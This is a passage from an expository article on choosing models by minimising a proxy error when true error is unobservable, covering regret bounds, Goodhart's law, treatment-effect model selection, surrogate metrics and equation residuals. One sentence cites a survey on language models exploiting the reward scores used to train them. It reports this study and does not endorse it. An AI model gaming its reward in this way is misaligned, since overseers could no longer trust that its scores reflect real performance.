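# Minimising an estimated error when the true error cannot be observed

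## True error, proxy error and what can go wrong between them

People often choose among models, policies, programs or designs by minimising an estimated error. They want the alternative with the smallest true error but cannot compute that error, so they compute a related quantity and take the alternative with the lowest value. Statisticians do this when they pick a regression model, hospitals when they pick a treatment rule from old records, and engineers when they pick among approximate solutions of an equation.

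The candidates are the alternatives under consideration, and $c$ denotes any one of them. The true error $E(c)$ is the quantity we want to minimise, but we cannot compute it during the search. The proxy $\hat{E}(c)$, which some fields call a surrogate, is the score we compute from observed data and use instead. The search is any procedure that goes through the candidates and returns the one with the lowest proxy. It may compare three models or pass through millions of parameter settings.

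Some papers maximise a goal instead of minimising an error, so their signs are the reverse of those used here. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write $G$ for the true goal and $M$ for the measure used in its place. They note that $G$ may be unusable because it takes too long to compute, is hard to describe, or is unknown.

### Why the true error is hidden

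When a doctor gives a patient a drug, the records show what happened but not the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the drug. Suppose several models each predict how much the drug helps patients with characteristics $x$. The target is $\tau(x)$, the average difference between the outcome with the drug and the outcome without it among such patients, and a model's true error is its average squared distance from $\tau$. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) points out that one can estimate $\tau$ from records under suitable assumptions, but that one of the two outcomes is missing for every patient. Held-out data, which machine learning normally uses to score predictions, therefore contain no observed effect to score against. As a substitute, *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) recommends discarding component models that predict outcomes very badly,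 then comparing the rest by an estimate of how patients would fare if doctors followed each model's advice. The paper acknowledges that this is an imperfect proxy, and that a component which predicts outcomes better can still produce a worse estimate of the treatment effect.

Labels can also be missing, as when a classifier trained at one hospital moves to another where the staff have the new patients' measurements but not yet their diagnoses. If the new population may differ from the old one in any way, estimating the classifier's error there is an ill-posed problem, according to *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026). For example, if the measurements fall into two regions, and the classifier marks everyone in one as ill and everyone in the other as healthy, it could be right every time or wrong every time, and the unlabelled measurements would look the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful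 Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this for prediction sets, which are lists of plausible labels. More unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of the distribution of inputs, but they do not show which way of assigning labels produced the data. Estimating the error therefore requires an assumption that links the two populations, such as that the same measurements carry the same risk of illness in both.

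A third case comes from numerical analysis. An engineer has several approximations $u_c$ to the unknown solution $u$ of an equation. The true error of each is its distance from $u$, which the engineer can't compute without knowing $u$. The engineer can compute how badly each $u_c$ fails to satisfy the equation, but this is a different quantity from the true error.

The true error is harder to observe in some problems than in others. A hospital can pay for diagnoses on a sample of its new patients, and a much finer computation can often stand in for the exact solution. But nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under the treatment they did not receive.

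### Taking the proxy apart

The proxy departs from the true error for reasons that have quite different consequences, so it helps to write them separately:

$$\hat{E}(c) = E(c) + b + d(c) + \varepsilon(c)$$

Here $b$ is the common bias, an error of the proxy that is the same for every candidate. For example, noise in laboratory measurements adds the same amount, on average, to every model's squared prediction error. The candidate-specific bias $d(c)$ differs between candidates. A score computed on the data used for fitting has such a bias, since it usually favours flexible models over rigid ones. The term $\varepsilon(c)$ is noise that changes with each fresh set of data and averages to zero over many such sets. The split between $b$ and $d(c)$ is a matter of convention. A convenient choice is to let $b$ be the average bias over all the candidates and $d(c)$ whatever remains.

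A composite proxy scales several error terms and adds them with weights. Changing the weights generally changes $d(c)$, so it may also change the winner.

The proxy gap puts all three departures into one number:

$$g(c) = E(c) - \hat{E}(c) = -\big(b + d(c) + \varepsilon(c)\big)$$

A positive gap means that the proxy flatters the candidate, whose true error is larger than its score.

### The regret identity

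Let $\hat{c}$ be the candidate with the lowest proxy and $c^*$ the one with the lowest true error. The regret is the price of having taken the first in place of the second, $E(\hat{c}) - E(c^*)$. Since $E(c) = \hat{E}(c) + g(c)$ for every candidate, substituting twice gives

$$E(\hat{c}) - E(c^*) = \big[\hat{E}(\hat{c}) - \hat{E}(c^*)\big] + \big[g(\hat{c}) - g(c^*)\big]$$

The search picked $\hat{c}$ because no candidate had a lower proxy, so the first bracket is zero or negative. It follows that

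$$E(\hat{c}) - E(c^*) \le g(\hat{c}) - g(c^*)$$

Regret is at most the difference between two proxy gaps, so the common bias $b$ cancels, however large it is.

Three candidates are enough to show this at work. One proxy subtracts 5 from every true error. Another subtracts 1, 2 and 8.

| Candidate | True error | Proxy with even subtraction | Proxy with uneven subtraction | Gap under uneven subtraction |
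|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 15 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

The even subtraction understates every error by 5, so A still has the lowest proxy error. Under the uneven subtraction, C has the lowest proxy error, 7, although its true error is the highest of the three. The regret from choosing C is 15 − 10 = 5, and the bound is 8 − 1 = 7. The regret is 2 below the bound because C's proxy error is 2 lower than A's (7 against 9), so the identity gives −2 + 7 = 5.

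The same algebra shows that the proxy reverses two candidates when the worse one's gap exceeds the better one's by more than its true error does. C's gap exceeds A's by 7 and its true error by only 5, so the two swap. B's gap exceeds A's by 1 and its true error by 2, so they stay in order. Candidates with nearly equal true errors are therefore easy to confuse, but choosing the worse one adds little true error. The proxy can favour a much worse candidate only if the difference in gaps is also large.

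The gaps are unknown, but the bound becomes usable when we can limit them by other means. If every gap lies within $\delta$ of some shared value, known or unknown, regret cannot exceed $2\delta$. In the example, the gaps run from 1 to 8, so all of them lie within 3.5 of 4.5, and the guarantee is again 7. Showing that a proxy is accurate on average over the candidates gives no such guarantee, because the search tends to select candidates whose estimation errors happen to make them look good, a tendency known as the optimizer's curse.

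### Estimating a level, ranking candidates, choosing one

People use a proxy for three purposes. Sometimes they want to estimate how large the true error is, to decide whether a model is good enough to use. Sometimes they want to rank the candidates, perhaps to choose a few promising ones for a more resource-intensive test. Sometimes they only want to find one good candidate.

Research on offline reinforcement learning, which learns and compares decision policies from logged data without running them, uses three separate measures to judge estimates of a policy's value. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) obtained reliable true values by running every policy in its actual environment, then computed the absolute error of the estimates, their Spearman rank correlation with the true values (1 for identical order, −1 for reversed order), and the regret. *Model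 Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies healthcare, omitted squared error on the ground that scores used for selection need only correlate well with the true values. That is reasonable for selection, but *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a reason to measure how far estimates are from the true values as well. Before deploying a policy, people may need to know in absolute terms how costly or dangerous it could be. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) still reports absolute error, rank correlation and regret.

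Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. The proxy that subtracts 5 from everything estimates levels poorly but ranks perfectly. If A, B and C instead receive scores of 11.5, 11 and 15, no score is off by more than 1.5, but B is selected, with a regret of 2. A proxy can also rank well overall and still select badly. Suppose it puts 99 of 100 candidates in the right order but places the worst one first. The rank correlation is high, at 0.94, but the regret is as large as it can be. Conversely, a proxy may find the best candidate and rank the rest badly.

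*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how language models exploit the scores used to train them, counts a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference. This definition allows a bias shared by all candidates, which leaves their order unchanged. But it is stricter than necessary when the goal is to find the single best candidate, because it rules out a proxy that only swaps two mediocre ones.

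Cross-validation can estimate the level of a model's error imprecisely and still choose the better model. The method divides the data into parts, fits a model on all but one, scores it on the part left out, and averages the scores over the parts. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,600 observations and ten input variables, and compared two prediction methods, regression forests and gradient boosting. Forests were noticeably more accurate on test data. Across the 1,000 runs, the two methods' cross-validation scores had almost indistinguishable distributions, but within each run forests consistently had the lower estimated error. Data sets with unusually noisy outcomes raised both scores together, and taking the difference removed that shared noise.

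Wager's algebra shows when to expect this. A method's cross-validation score is the sum of three terms. The first is the error that the ideal predictor would make on the same data, which is identical for all methods. The second is the method's excess error, which is what we want to compare. The third is a cross-term, which is noise specific to the method. If the method's typical distance from the ideal predictor shrinks with the sample size $n$ as $n^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 1/4 and 1/2, then the shared term fluctuates by about $n^{-1/2}$, the excess error is about $n^{-2\gamma}$, and the method-specific noise is about $n^{-1/2-\gamma}$. With a million observations, $\gamma = 1/3$ and all constants set to one, these are 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. The shared noise is ten times larger than the excess error, so a single score can't be used to measure a method's excess error. But the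 shared noise cancels when two methods are compared on the same data, and the remaining noise is ten times smaller than the excess error, so the comparison is reliable.

The comparison is not always safe. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, names two conditions for picking the better model: a real difference in quality must exist, and the noise in the estimates must be small enough not to obscure it. He illustrates the second with a tiny example. The data are pure noise around zero, with variance 1. One predictor always answers 0, which is correct, and its rival answers with the average of the training data, which is slightly off. The difference between their held-out errors (rival minus correct) works out as

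$$\bar{Y}_{\text{train}}^2 - 2\,\bar{Y}_{\text{test}}\,\bar{Y}_{\text{train}}$$

where the bars denote averages. If half the data go to training and half to testing, both averages shrink at the same rate as the sample grows, and so do the two terms. For normally distributed data the rival wins about 35% of the time, and collecting more data never lowers that figure. Whether this matters depends on the use. For somebody trying to identify the true model it is a serious defect. For somebody who only wants accurate predictions the regret is $\bar{Y}_{\text{train}}^2$, typically below 0.001 with a thousand training cases.

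### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies comes from a paper on Britain's experience of monetary policy, which the British economist Charles Goodhart gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper the next year, credits it with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart later called the statement a throwaway line in a speech, in an interview for the book *Tickbox* quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its more familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

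According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account in Goodhart's name that was reposted online, central banks in the early 1970s tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had so far had the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Selection alone would produce some of this difference, because the steadiest record among several is likely to be partly due to luck. Some of it may also have been a response to the targets themselves. The law's original wording does not distinguish between these two causes.

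*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates the ways a proxy can fail into four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. For example, a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets players who are more exceptional in height than in skill (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the person using the proxy acts on the system and the action breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when someone uses a wind-speed model to site many windmills and the windmills slow the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals exploit the proxy or respond to it in ways that break its link to the intended goal.

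The categories are informal, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes them as a useful way to separate cases but not a full formalisation. They still map onto the algebra. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection from a fixed set of candidates. The noise $\varepsilon(c)$ is enough to produce regressional effects, and extremal effects arise when $d(c)$ becomes strongly negative among the candidates with the lowest scores. Causal and adversarial effects need somebody to act, and the action can change $E(c)$, $\hat{E}(c)$ or the set of candidates. The regret identity still holds afterwards, but with new gaps, and gaps measured before anyone acted on the score are weak evidence about the new ones.

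## Choosing the estimate: why the more accurate one can rank candidates worse

We can lose a good candidate when the proxy gap, the difference between the estimated and true error, varies between candidates. One proxy can therefore estimate every candidate's error more closely than another and still rank the candidates worse. Researchers have encountered this problem when choosing between models of a treatment's effect and when choosing a fast business metric to stand in for a slow one.

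### The true error of a treatment-effect model

The hidden target for these models, $\tau(x)$, is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. If $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a patient's outcomes with and without the treatment, then

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

A candidate model $c$ with estimates $\hat{\tau}_c(x)$ has the true error

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{\tau}_c(X) - \tau(X))^2\big]$$

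Researchers call this PEHE, short for precision in estimating heterogeneous effects. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Some take the square root, which doesn't change the order of the candidates.

Held-out data can't supply $\tau$, but expanding the square shows how much is missing:

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{\tau}_c(X)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{\tau}_c(X)\,\tau(X)] + \mathbb{E}[\tau(X)^2]$$

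We can compute the first term from the patients' characteristics alone. The last term is unknown but identical for every candidate. The middle term contains the unknown effect only inside a weighted average, which we can estimate under two assumptions. Unconfoundedness means the records include every characteristic that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Overlap means every kind of patient had some chance of receiving either treatment.

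Gao (2024), in *Trustworthy assessment of heterogeneous treatment effect estimator via analysis of relative error*, uses this to estimate the difference between two models' errors directly, so that $\mathbb{E}[\tau(X)^2]$ cancels. In one demonstration, he deliberately used poor auxiliary models (the models of outcomes and treatment that the evaluation relies on). Two methods then gave negative estimates for the separate errors, even though an average of squares cannot be negative. Only his confidence interval for the difference contained the true value. The interval also narrows when the two models being compared make similar predictions, because they share most of the noise.

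### Three families of criteria

The simplest criterion ignores the effect and scores how well a model predicts the outcome that each patient had. Even with unlimited data, this can choose the model with the worse estimate of the effect. Suppose that patients of some kind would score 10 with the drug and 8 without it, so the true effect is 2. One model predicts 11 and 7, so its errors are 1 and −1 and its estimated effect is 4. Another predicts 13 and 11, so both its errors are 3 but its estimated effect is 2. The criterion favours the first model, whose squared error on the outcomes is 1 against 9, although its squared error on the effect is 4 and the second model's is 0. The criterion also can't score models that estimate the effect directly without predicting the two outcomes.

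A plug-in criterion fits a further effect model $\tilde{\tau}$ to the validation data and treats it as if it were the truth:

$$\hat{E}_{\text{plug}}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{\tau}_c(X_i) - \tilde{\tau}(X_i)\big)^2$$

This can score any candidate. But whoever uses it must first choose a good $\tilde{\tau}$, which is the original problem again.

A pseudo-outcome criterion replaces $\tilde{\tau}(X_i)$ with a noisy number for each patient that equals the effect on average. The best-known version is the doubly robust pseudo-outcome:

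$$\tilde{Y} = \tilde{\mu}_1(X) - \tilde{\mu}_0(X) + \frac{A\,(Y - \tilde{\mu}_1(X))}{\tilde{\pi}(X)} - \frac{(1-A)(Y - \tilde{\mu}_0(X))}{1 - \tilde{\pi}(X)}$$

Here $A$ is 1 for a treated patient and 0 otherwise, $\tilde{\mu}_1$ and $\tilde{\mu}_0$ predict the outcome with and without treatment, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the estimated probability of treatment. The last two terms correct the predictions using the patient's actual outcome, with more weight on patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them.

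Suppose the true outcomes are still 10 with the drug and 8 without it, a quarter of the patients receive the drug, and $\tilde{\mu}_1$ wrongly predicts 9. Ignoring individual variation, an untreated patient has a pseudo-outcome of $9 - 8 = 1$, and a treated patient has one of $1 + (10 - 9)/0.25 = 5$. The average is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2$, so the correction gives the true effect despite the wrong prediction. The average would also be right if the outcome predictions were correct and the treatment probabilities wrong, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

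The individual values are far from 2, however, and this inflates the score. When the pseudo-outcome is right on average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{\tau}_c(X) - \tilde{Y})^2\big] = E(c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\tilde{Y} \mid X)\big]$$

In the example the variance is 3. A perfect model, which answers 2, scores 3, and a model that answers 3 scores 4. Both scores are 3 too high, but the difference between them is correct. The variance adds the same bias to every model's score, so with enough patients it doesn't affect which model is chosen.

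### Congeniality bias

The errors of a plug-in model do more damage. Expanding its score for one kind of patient gives

$$(\hat{\tau}_c - \tilde{\tau})^2 = (\hat{\tau}_c - \tau)^2 + (\tilde{\tau} - \tau)^2 - 2(\hat{\tau}_c - \tau)(\tilde{\tau} - \tau)$$

The middle term is the same for every candidate, but the last term lowers the score of candidates that make the same mistakes as the plug-in. If the true effect is 2 and the plug-in estimate is 4, a candidate estimate of 4.5 scores 0.25 and a candidate estimate of 1 scores 9, though their true squared errors are 6.25 and 1.

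A criterion favours candidates built like its own plug-in model. Curth and van der Schaar (2023) call this congeniality bias in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*. Fitting the candidate and the plug-in model on separate patients doesn't remove the bias, because if both are linear, for example, they will still miss the same curve.

To measure the bias, they took patient characteristics from a public benchmark and simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. They varied how many characteristics influenced the effect, whether treatment was random, and whether linear models could represent the effect. The ten candidates were five ways of estimating an effect, each implemented with both linear regression and boosted decision trees. A T-learner, for example, fits separate outcome models to treated and untreated patients and subtracts their predictions, while an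 S-learner fits one model with the treatment as an input. By default they used 1,000 patients for fitting and 500 for selection, and they repeated every setting 20 times.

For the runs in which a criterion missed the best candidate, they then counted what it chose instead, since choosing a candidate of its own type is no sign of bias when that candidate is the best. Plug-in criteria clearly favoured their own type, most of all the S-learner and a variant of it. Pseudo-outcome criteria did so much less. Criteria also tended to choose candidates that used their own fitting method, whether linear or tree-based, except that linear pseudo-outcome criteria chose tree-based candidates more often.

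Pseudo-outcome criteria performed best overall, but no criterion was best in every setting. Outcome prediction did badly in some settings even when it could score every candidate, and weighting the patients to correct for non-random treatment made no difference. Models selected by the other criteria predicted outcomes worse but effects better, as in the example of 11 and 7 against 13 and 11.

Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation*, ran a much larger comparison, with 34 criteria, 415 candidate models and 78 data sets. Seventy-five of the data sets came from a 2016 data-analysis competition, and the other three came from generative models fitted to real records. They tuned each criterion's auxiliary models with automated software, whereas earlier studies had searched a small grid of settings by hand. The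 table gives the regret as a percentage of the error of the best available candidate.

| Criterion | Competition data | LaLonde CPS | LaLonde PSID | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner plug-in | 56 | 16 | 42 | 31 |
| Doubly robust, T-learner predictions | 56 | 16 | 41 | 32 |
| S-learner plug-in | 95 | 90 | 74 | 29 |
| Pseudo-outcome from treatment probabilities alone | 321 | 25 | 32 | 37 |
| Matching with the most similar patient | 360 | 23 | 50 | 38 |
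| R-loss | 400 | 83 | 67 | 60 |

The T-learner plug-in was among the worst criteria in Curth and van der Schaar's experiments, but in Mahajan and colleagues' it performs as well as the doubly robust one. The R-loss, a criterion built on the residuals of outcome and treatment, went from one of the best to one of the worst. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the plug-in's success to tuning, and the algebra supports them, because the discount for shared mistakes shrinks to zero as $\tilde{\tau}$ approaches $\tau$. The success may also be partly an artefact of the experimental setup. They used the same software to fit the plug-in and the outcome models inside the candidates, which may have made the plug-in a good match for many of them.

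They also tried selecting in two steps. Each type of model first nominated its best member, using a criterion suited to that type, and the main criterion then chose among the nominees. This did better in about 29% of the comparisons and was never significantly worse. It helped the erratic criteria most, because the short list protected them from the candidates on which they failed worst. On the competition data, one criterion that scored models by the estimated value of the treatment policy they implied had an average regret of about ten million times the best error, and the two-step procedure cut it to about four times.

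Another option is a selection criterion that needs no auxiliary models. *Unveiling the Potential of Robustness in Selecting Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimators* (2024) proposes one, designed to select models that still perform well when the patient population shifts, but acknowledges that it does not solve every case.

### Which individual predictions to trust

The variance of the pseudo-outcome is harmless when we compare whole models. It becomes harmful when the candidates are patients. Lu, Chi and Zhang (2026), in *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions*, start from a finished model and try to find the patients for whom its predicted effect is accurate enough to act on. For a patient with characteristics $X$ and true error $|\hat{\tau}(X) - \tau(X)|$,

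$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{\tau}(X) - \tilde{Y})^2 \mid X\big] = (\hat{\tau}(X) - \tau(X))^2 + \text{Var}(\tilde{Y} \mid X)$$

The variance now differs between candidates. A patient with a squared error of 1 and a variance of 20 has an expected score of 21, and looks worse than one with a squared error of 9 and a variance of 3, whose expected score is 12.

Their method estimates the variance for each patient, subtracts a fraction of it from the estimated error, and trains a second model to predict the remaining error from the patient's characteristics. It then compares each new patient's predicted error with those of past patients whose estimated error was above the tolerance. Finally, it selects a group in which the expected share of inaccurate predictions should stay below a chosen limit, such as 10%. In simulations where the noise varied between patients, the method found many more of the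 accurate predictions than the uncorrected score, with a similar rate of mistakes. The best fraction depended on the data. They used 0.65 in an ordinary setting but only 0.15 where outcomes had extreme values and some patients were almost certain to receive one treatment.

The guarantee assumes unconfoundedness, overlap, that new patients resemble the past ones used for comparison, and that the estimated errors fall on the correct side of the tolerance. Lu and colleagues show that wrong labels raise the limit by at most the number of new patients times the expected share of labels that are wrong. With 100 new patients and 1% of labels wrong, this can add 1 to the limit on a quantity that can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

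The variance estimate also has a problem. It comes from regressing $(\hat{\tau} - \tilde{Y})^2$ on the characteristics, and by the paper's own identity that regression estimates the sum of squared error and variance. Subtracting all of it would remove the error to be measured along with the noise, which may partly explain why a partial subtraction worked better.

### A fast metric in place of a slow one

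Companies test product changes with A/B tests, which randomly assign customers to the old or the new version. The outcome they care about, such as profit or retention over a year, is often too slow and noisy to decide a short test, so they use a faster metric instead. The candidates here are the faster metrics they could use.

The fast metric that best predicts the slow outcome among customers may not predict how a change affects that outcome. Customers who are enthusiastic about a shop may both visit and buy often, in which case a change that produces more visits need not produce more sales. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) shows that common causes of this kind bias the estimated effects in general. We also can't choose a metric by how well a change's effect on it tracks the effect on the slow outcome from person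 to person, because nobody observes either effect for an individual, and even infinitely many randomised trials would not identify their correlation.

A related method predicts the slow outcome from the fast metrics and measures the treatment's effect on the prediction. It assumes that people with the same fast metrics have the same average slow outcome whether or not they got the treatment. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) tested the method on an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers by hiding most of the purchases. The estimated effect was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals covered the effect only 7% of the time. A statistical test of the assumption flagged a violation in only 11% of the trials.

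Past experiments offer evidence of a different kind. If a company has run hundreds of tests and eventually measured the slow outcome in each, it can see which fast metrics moved with it. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a fast metric as the correlation between its estimated effect and the true effect on the slow one. Writing $\Delta^N$ and $\Delta^P$ for the true effects on the slow and fast metrics, and $V$ for the variance of the sampling error in the fast metric's estimated effect, they obtain

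$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{corr}(\Delta^N, \Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1 + V/\text{Var}(\Delta^P)}}$$

The best metric can therefore depend on the size of the experiment. Suppose metric 1 has a true correlation of 0.8 and a noise ratio $V/\text{Var}(\Delta^P)$ of 3, while metric 2 has a true correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.25. Their qualities are 0.40 and 0.45, so metric 2 is better. With ten times as many customers, the noise ratios fall to a tenth and the qualities become 0.70 and 0.49, so metric 1 is better.

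The same reasoning supplies weights for a composite. Let $r$ hold the covariances of the fast metrics' true effects with those of the slow metric, $\Lambda$ the covariances of the true effects among the fast metrics, and $\Xi$ the covariances of their sampling errors. The weights $w$, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, maximise

$$\frac{w^\top r}{\sqrt{w^\top(\Lambda + \Xi)\,w}}$$

Investors solve the same problem when they seek the highest return for a given risk. As in a portfolio, two correlated metrics will not both receive a large weight.

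Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this with three metrics and 307 past tests of an industrial recommendation system, fitting the weights on some tests and evaluating them on others. Their main score was the number of tests in which the fast and slow metrics both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved in opposite directions, rescaled. The composite scored 0.67. The best single metric and an earlier method whose weights were chosen to maximise this score both reached 0.61. The single metric detected a significant effect in only 6% of the tests, compared with 18% for the composite. The procedure assumes that future experiments resemble past ones, and the score relies on noisy estimates of the slow metric.

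### Removing a known bias

To find $r$ and $\Lambda$, Tripuraneni and colleagues first had to correct the archive for correlated sampling errors. Each experiment estimates the effects on both metrics from the same customers, so if the new version happens to receive more big spenders, both estimates rise even when the change does nothing. The covariance observed across experiments is therefore the covariance of the true effects plus that of the sampling errors. The errors can make the observed correlation much higher than the true one. In a synthetic illustration, they set the correlation at 0.2 for the true effects and 0.7 for the errors, and gave the errors twice the variance of the true effects. These settings imply an observed correlation of 0.53.

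*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) shows that estimating the shared error and subtracting it can make the ranking worse, even if the subtraction is exact. In its example, the true effects of two fast metrics, A and B, have covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with those of the slow metric. A higher covariance is better, so A should rank first. A is also more closely related to the slow metric among individual customers, so it has more shared error, 1.0 against 0.4 for B.

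| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shared sampling error | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The uncorrected figures are badly wrong but in the right order. Subtracting the shared error recovers the true values of 1.0 and 0.8, which shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the noise almost the same. This is because the company estimates the shared error from millions of customers, so nearly all the noise comes from the observed covariances, which it estimates from a limited number of experiments. If the standard error of the gap is 0.4 and the noise is normal, the uncorrected order is right 98% of the time and the corrected order 69%. For the corrected order to be right 98% of the time, the standard error must be four times smaller, which takes sixteen times as many experiments.

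The shared error is a candidate-specific bias, but in this example it pushes the candidates further apart in the correct order.

Whether real metrics behave like A and B has to be checked with data. Provenzano examined 262 experiments on one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each arm. He considered 69 candidates, 14 of them single metrics and the rest composites of those 14. The slow metric was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. To measure how well a candidate's true effects tracked profit, he randomly split each experiment's customers into two halves, then estimated the effect on the candidate from one half and on profit from the other. Because the halves contained different customers, their sampling errors were independent and there was no shared error to subtract.

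Candidates with more shared error, expressed as a correlation, tended to track profit better. The rank correlation was 0.65 across all 69 candidates but 0.50 across the 14 single metrics, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90 for the latter, so the evidence is weaker than the number of candidates implies.

He then built a simulation from the archive's measurements, in which he knew the correct ranking and gave every correction the exact shared error. The middle column below gives the pair accuracy, the probability of putting two candidates in the right order. For the last column, he rebuilt the simulation with no shared error.

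| Method | Shared error as in the archive | No shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects only the fast metric's own noise | 0.854 | 0.807 |
| No correction | 0.817 | 0.602 |
| Removes part of the shared error | 0.788 | 0.807 |
| Removes all of it, reports a slope | 0.730 | 0.715 |
| Removes all of it, divides by the spread of the candidate's true effects | 0.643 | 0.632 |

With the shared error, the most aggressive correction in the table ranks candidates 17 points worse than no correction. A variant that also divides by the estimated spread of the true effects on profit fell to 0.421, mainly because it often had no usable value. A standard random-effects meta-analysis estimated the true correlations with almost no bias (0.006, against −0.187 without correction) but still ranked candidates about ten points worse than no correction. The typical error of its correlation estimates was also larger,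 because the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed.

The best method also depends on how the ranking will be used. The mild correction at the top of the table ordered the most pairs correctly, but its top five candidates included only 52% of the true top five, compared with 67% without correction.

Provenzano also checked the simulation against real decisions. He ranked the candidates on half of the experiments and used each candidate to decide which changes to launch in the other half. He based those decisions on one group of customers and measured the resulting profit on another. The rank correlation between a candidate's score and its realised profit was 0.249 without correction and 0.124 with the most aggressive correction in the table. None of the seven differences from the uncorrected ranking was statistically significant by itself, but six had the sign that the simulation predicted.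 When he used the same customers for both decisions and profits, the uncorrected correlation rose to 0.562 because the two measurements shared error.

### When the correction helps

The last column of the table shows a case without shared error. The uncorrected ranking drops to 0.602 there, below every correction listed, because it has lost the information that had been improving it.

The correction also works when the shared error favours the worse candidate. Customers who click more also tend to buy more, but a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. If A had a shared error of 0.4 and B of 1.0, their observed covariances would be 1.4 and 1.8, and B would wrongly rank first. More experiments would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking, whereas subtracting the shared error would restore the correct order.

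Even where the shared error is informative, removing it improves the ranking once the archive is large enough. With unlimited experiments, the most aggressive correction in the simulation orders every pair correctly, while the uncorrected ranking orders only 90.9% of them correctly. The number of experiments needed depends on how precisely they measure the slow metric. In Provenzano's archive, only about a tenth of the variation in measured profit effects reflected true differences between experiments, and removing all the shared error did not improve the ranking even with 1,000 experiments. When he raised that share to 60% in the simulation, the version that reports a slope ranked better with 262 experiments, and at 95% it needed only 50.

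His archive may be closer to the turning point than these figures suggest. In a simplified model, he derived a formula for the number of experiments at which subtraction starts to help. The formula gives about 605 when the link between shared error and true alignment is measured with correlations, and about 151 when it is measured with covariances. The archive has 262 experiments, which is between the two.

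## Scores that leave part of the error unmeasured: equation residuals and label-free validation

The criteria for treatment-effect models estimate the error we care about, though noisily. In some other searches, the score measures something else, such as how well a candidate satisfies an equation or how confident a classifier is about patients whose diagnoses are unknown. A candidate can then score very well while most of its error goes unmeasured.

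### Residual and error in a linear system

Suppose we want the numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ that satisfy $u_1 = 1$ and $0.01\,u_2 = 0.01$. In matrix form this is $Au = b$, where $A$ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The solution is $(1, 1)$, but suppose we can only test candidates. The residual $r = Au_c - b$ is the amount by which a candidate $u_c$ fails to satisfy the equations.

| Candidate | Residual | Size of residual | Error | Size of error |
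|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| (1, 3) | (0, 0.02) | 0.02 | (0, 2) | 2 |

Minimising the residual selects (1, 3), whose error is twenty times the other candidate's. The matrix multiplies $u_2$ by 0.01, so an error of 2 in $u_2$ changes the residual by only 0.02.

Since $Au = b$, subtracting gives $A(u_c - u) = r$, and therefore $u_c - u = A^{-1}r$. Write $\|A\|$ for the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. Then

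$$\frac{\|r\|}{\|A\|} \;\le\; \|u_c - u\| \;\le\; \|A^{-1}\|\,\|r\|$$

Here $\|A\| = 1$ and $\|A^{-1}\| = 100$, so the residuals place the error of (1.1, 1) between 0.1 and 10, and that of (1, 3) between 0.02 and 2. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the residuals alone which candidate is better.

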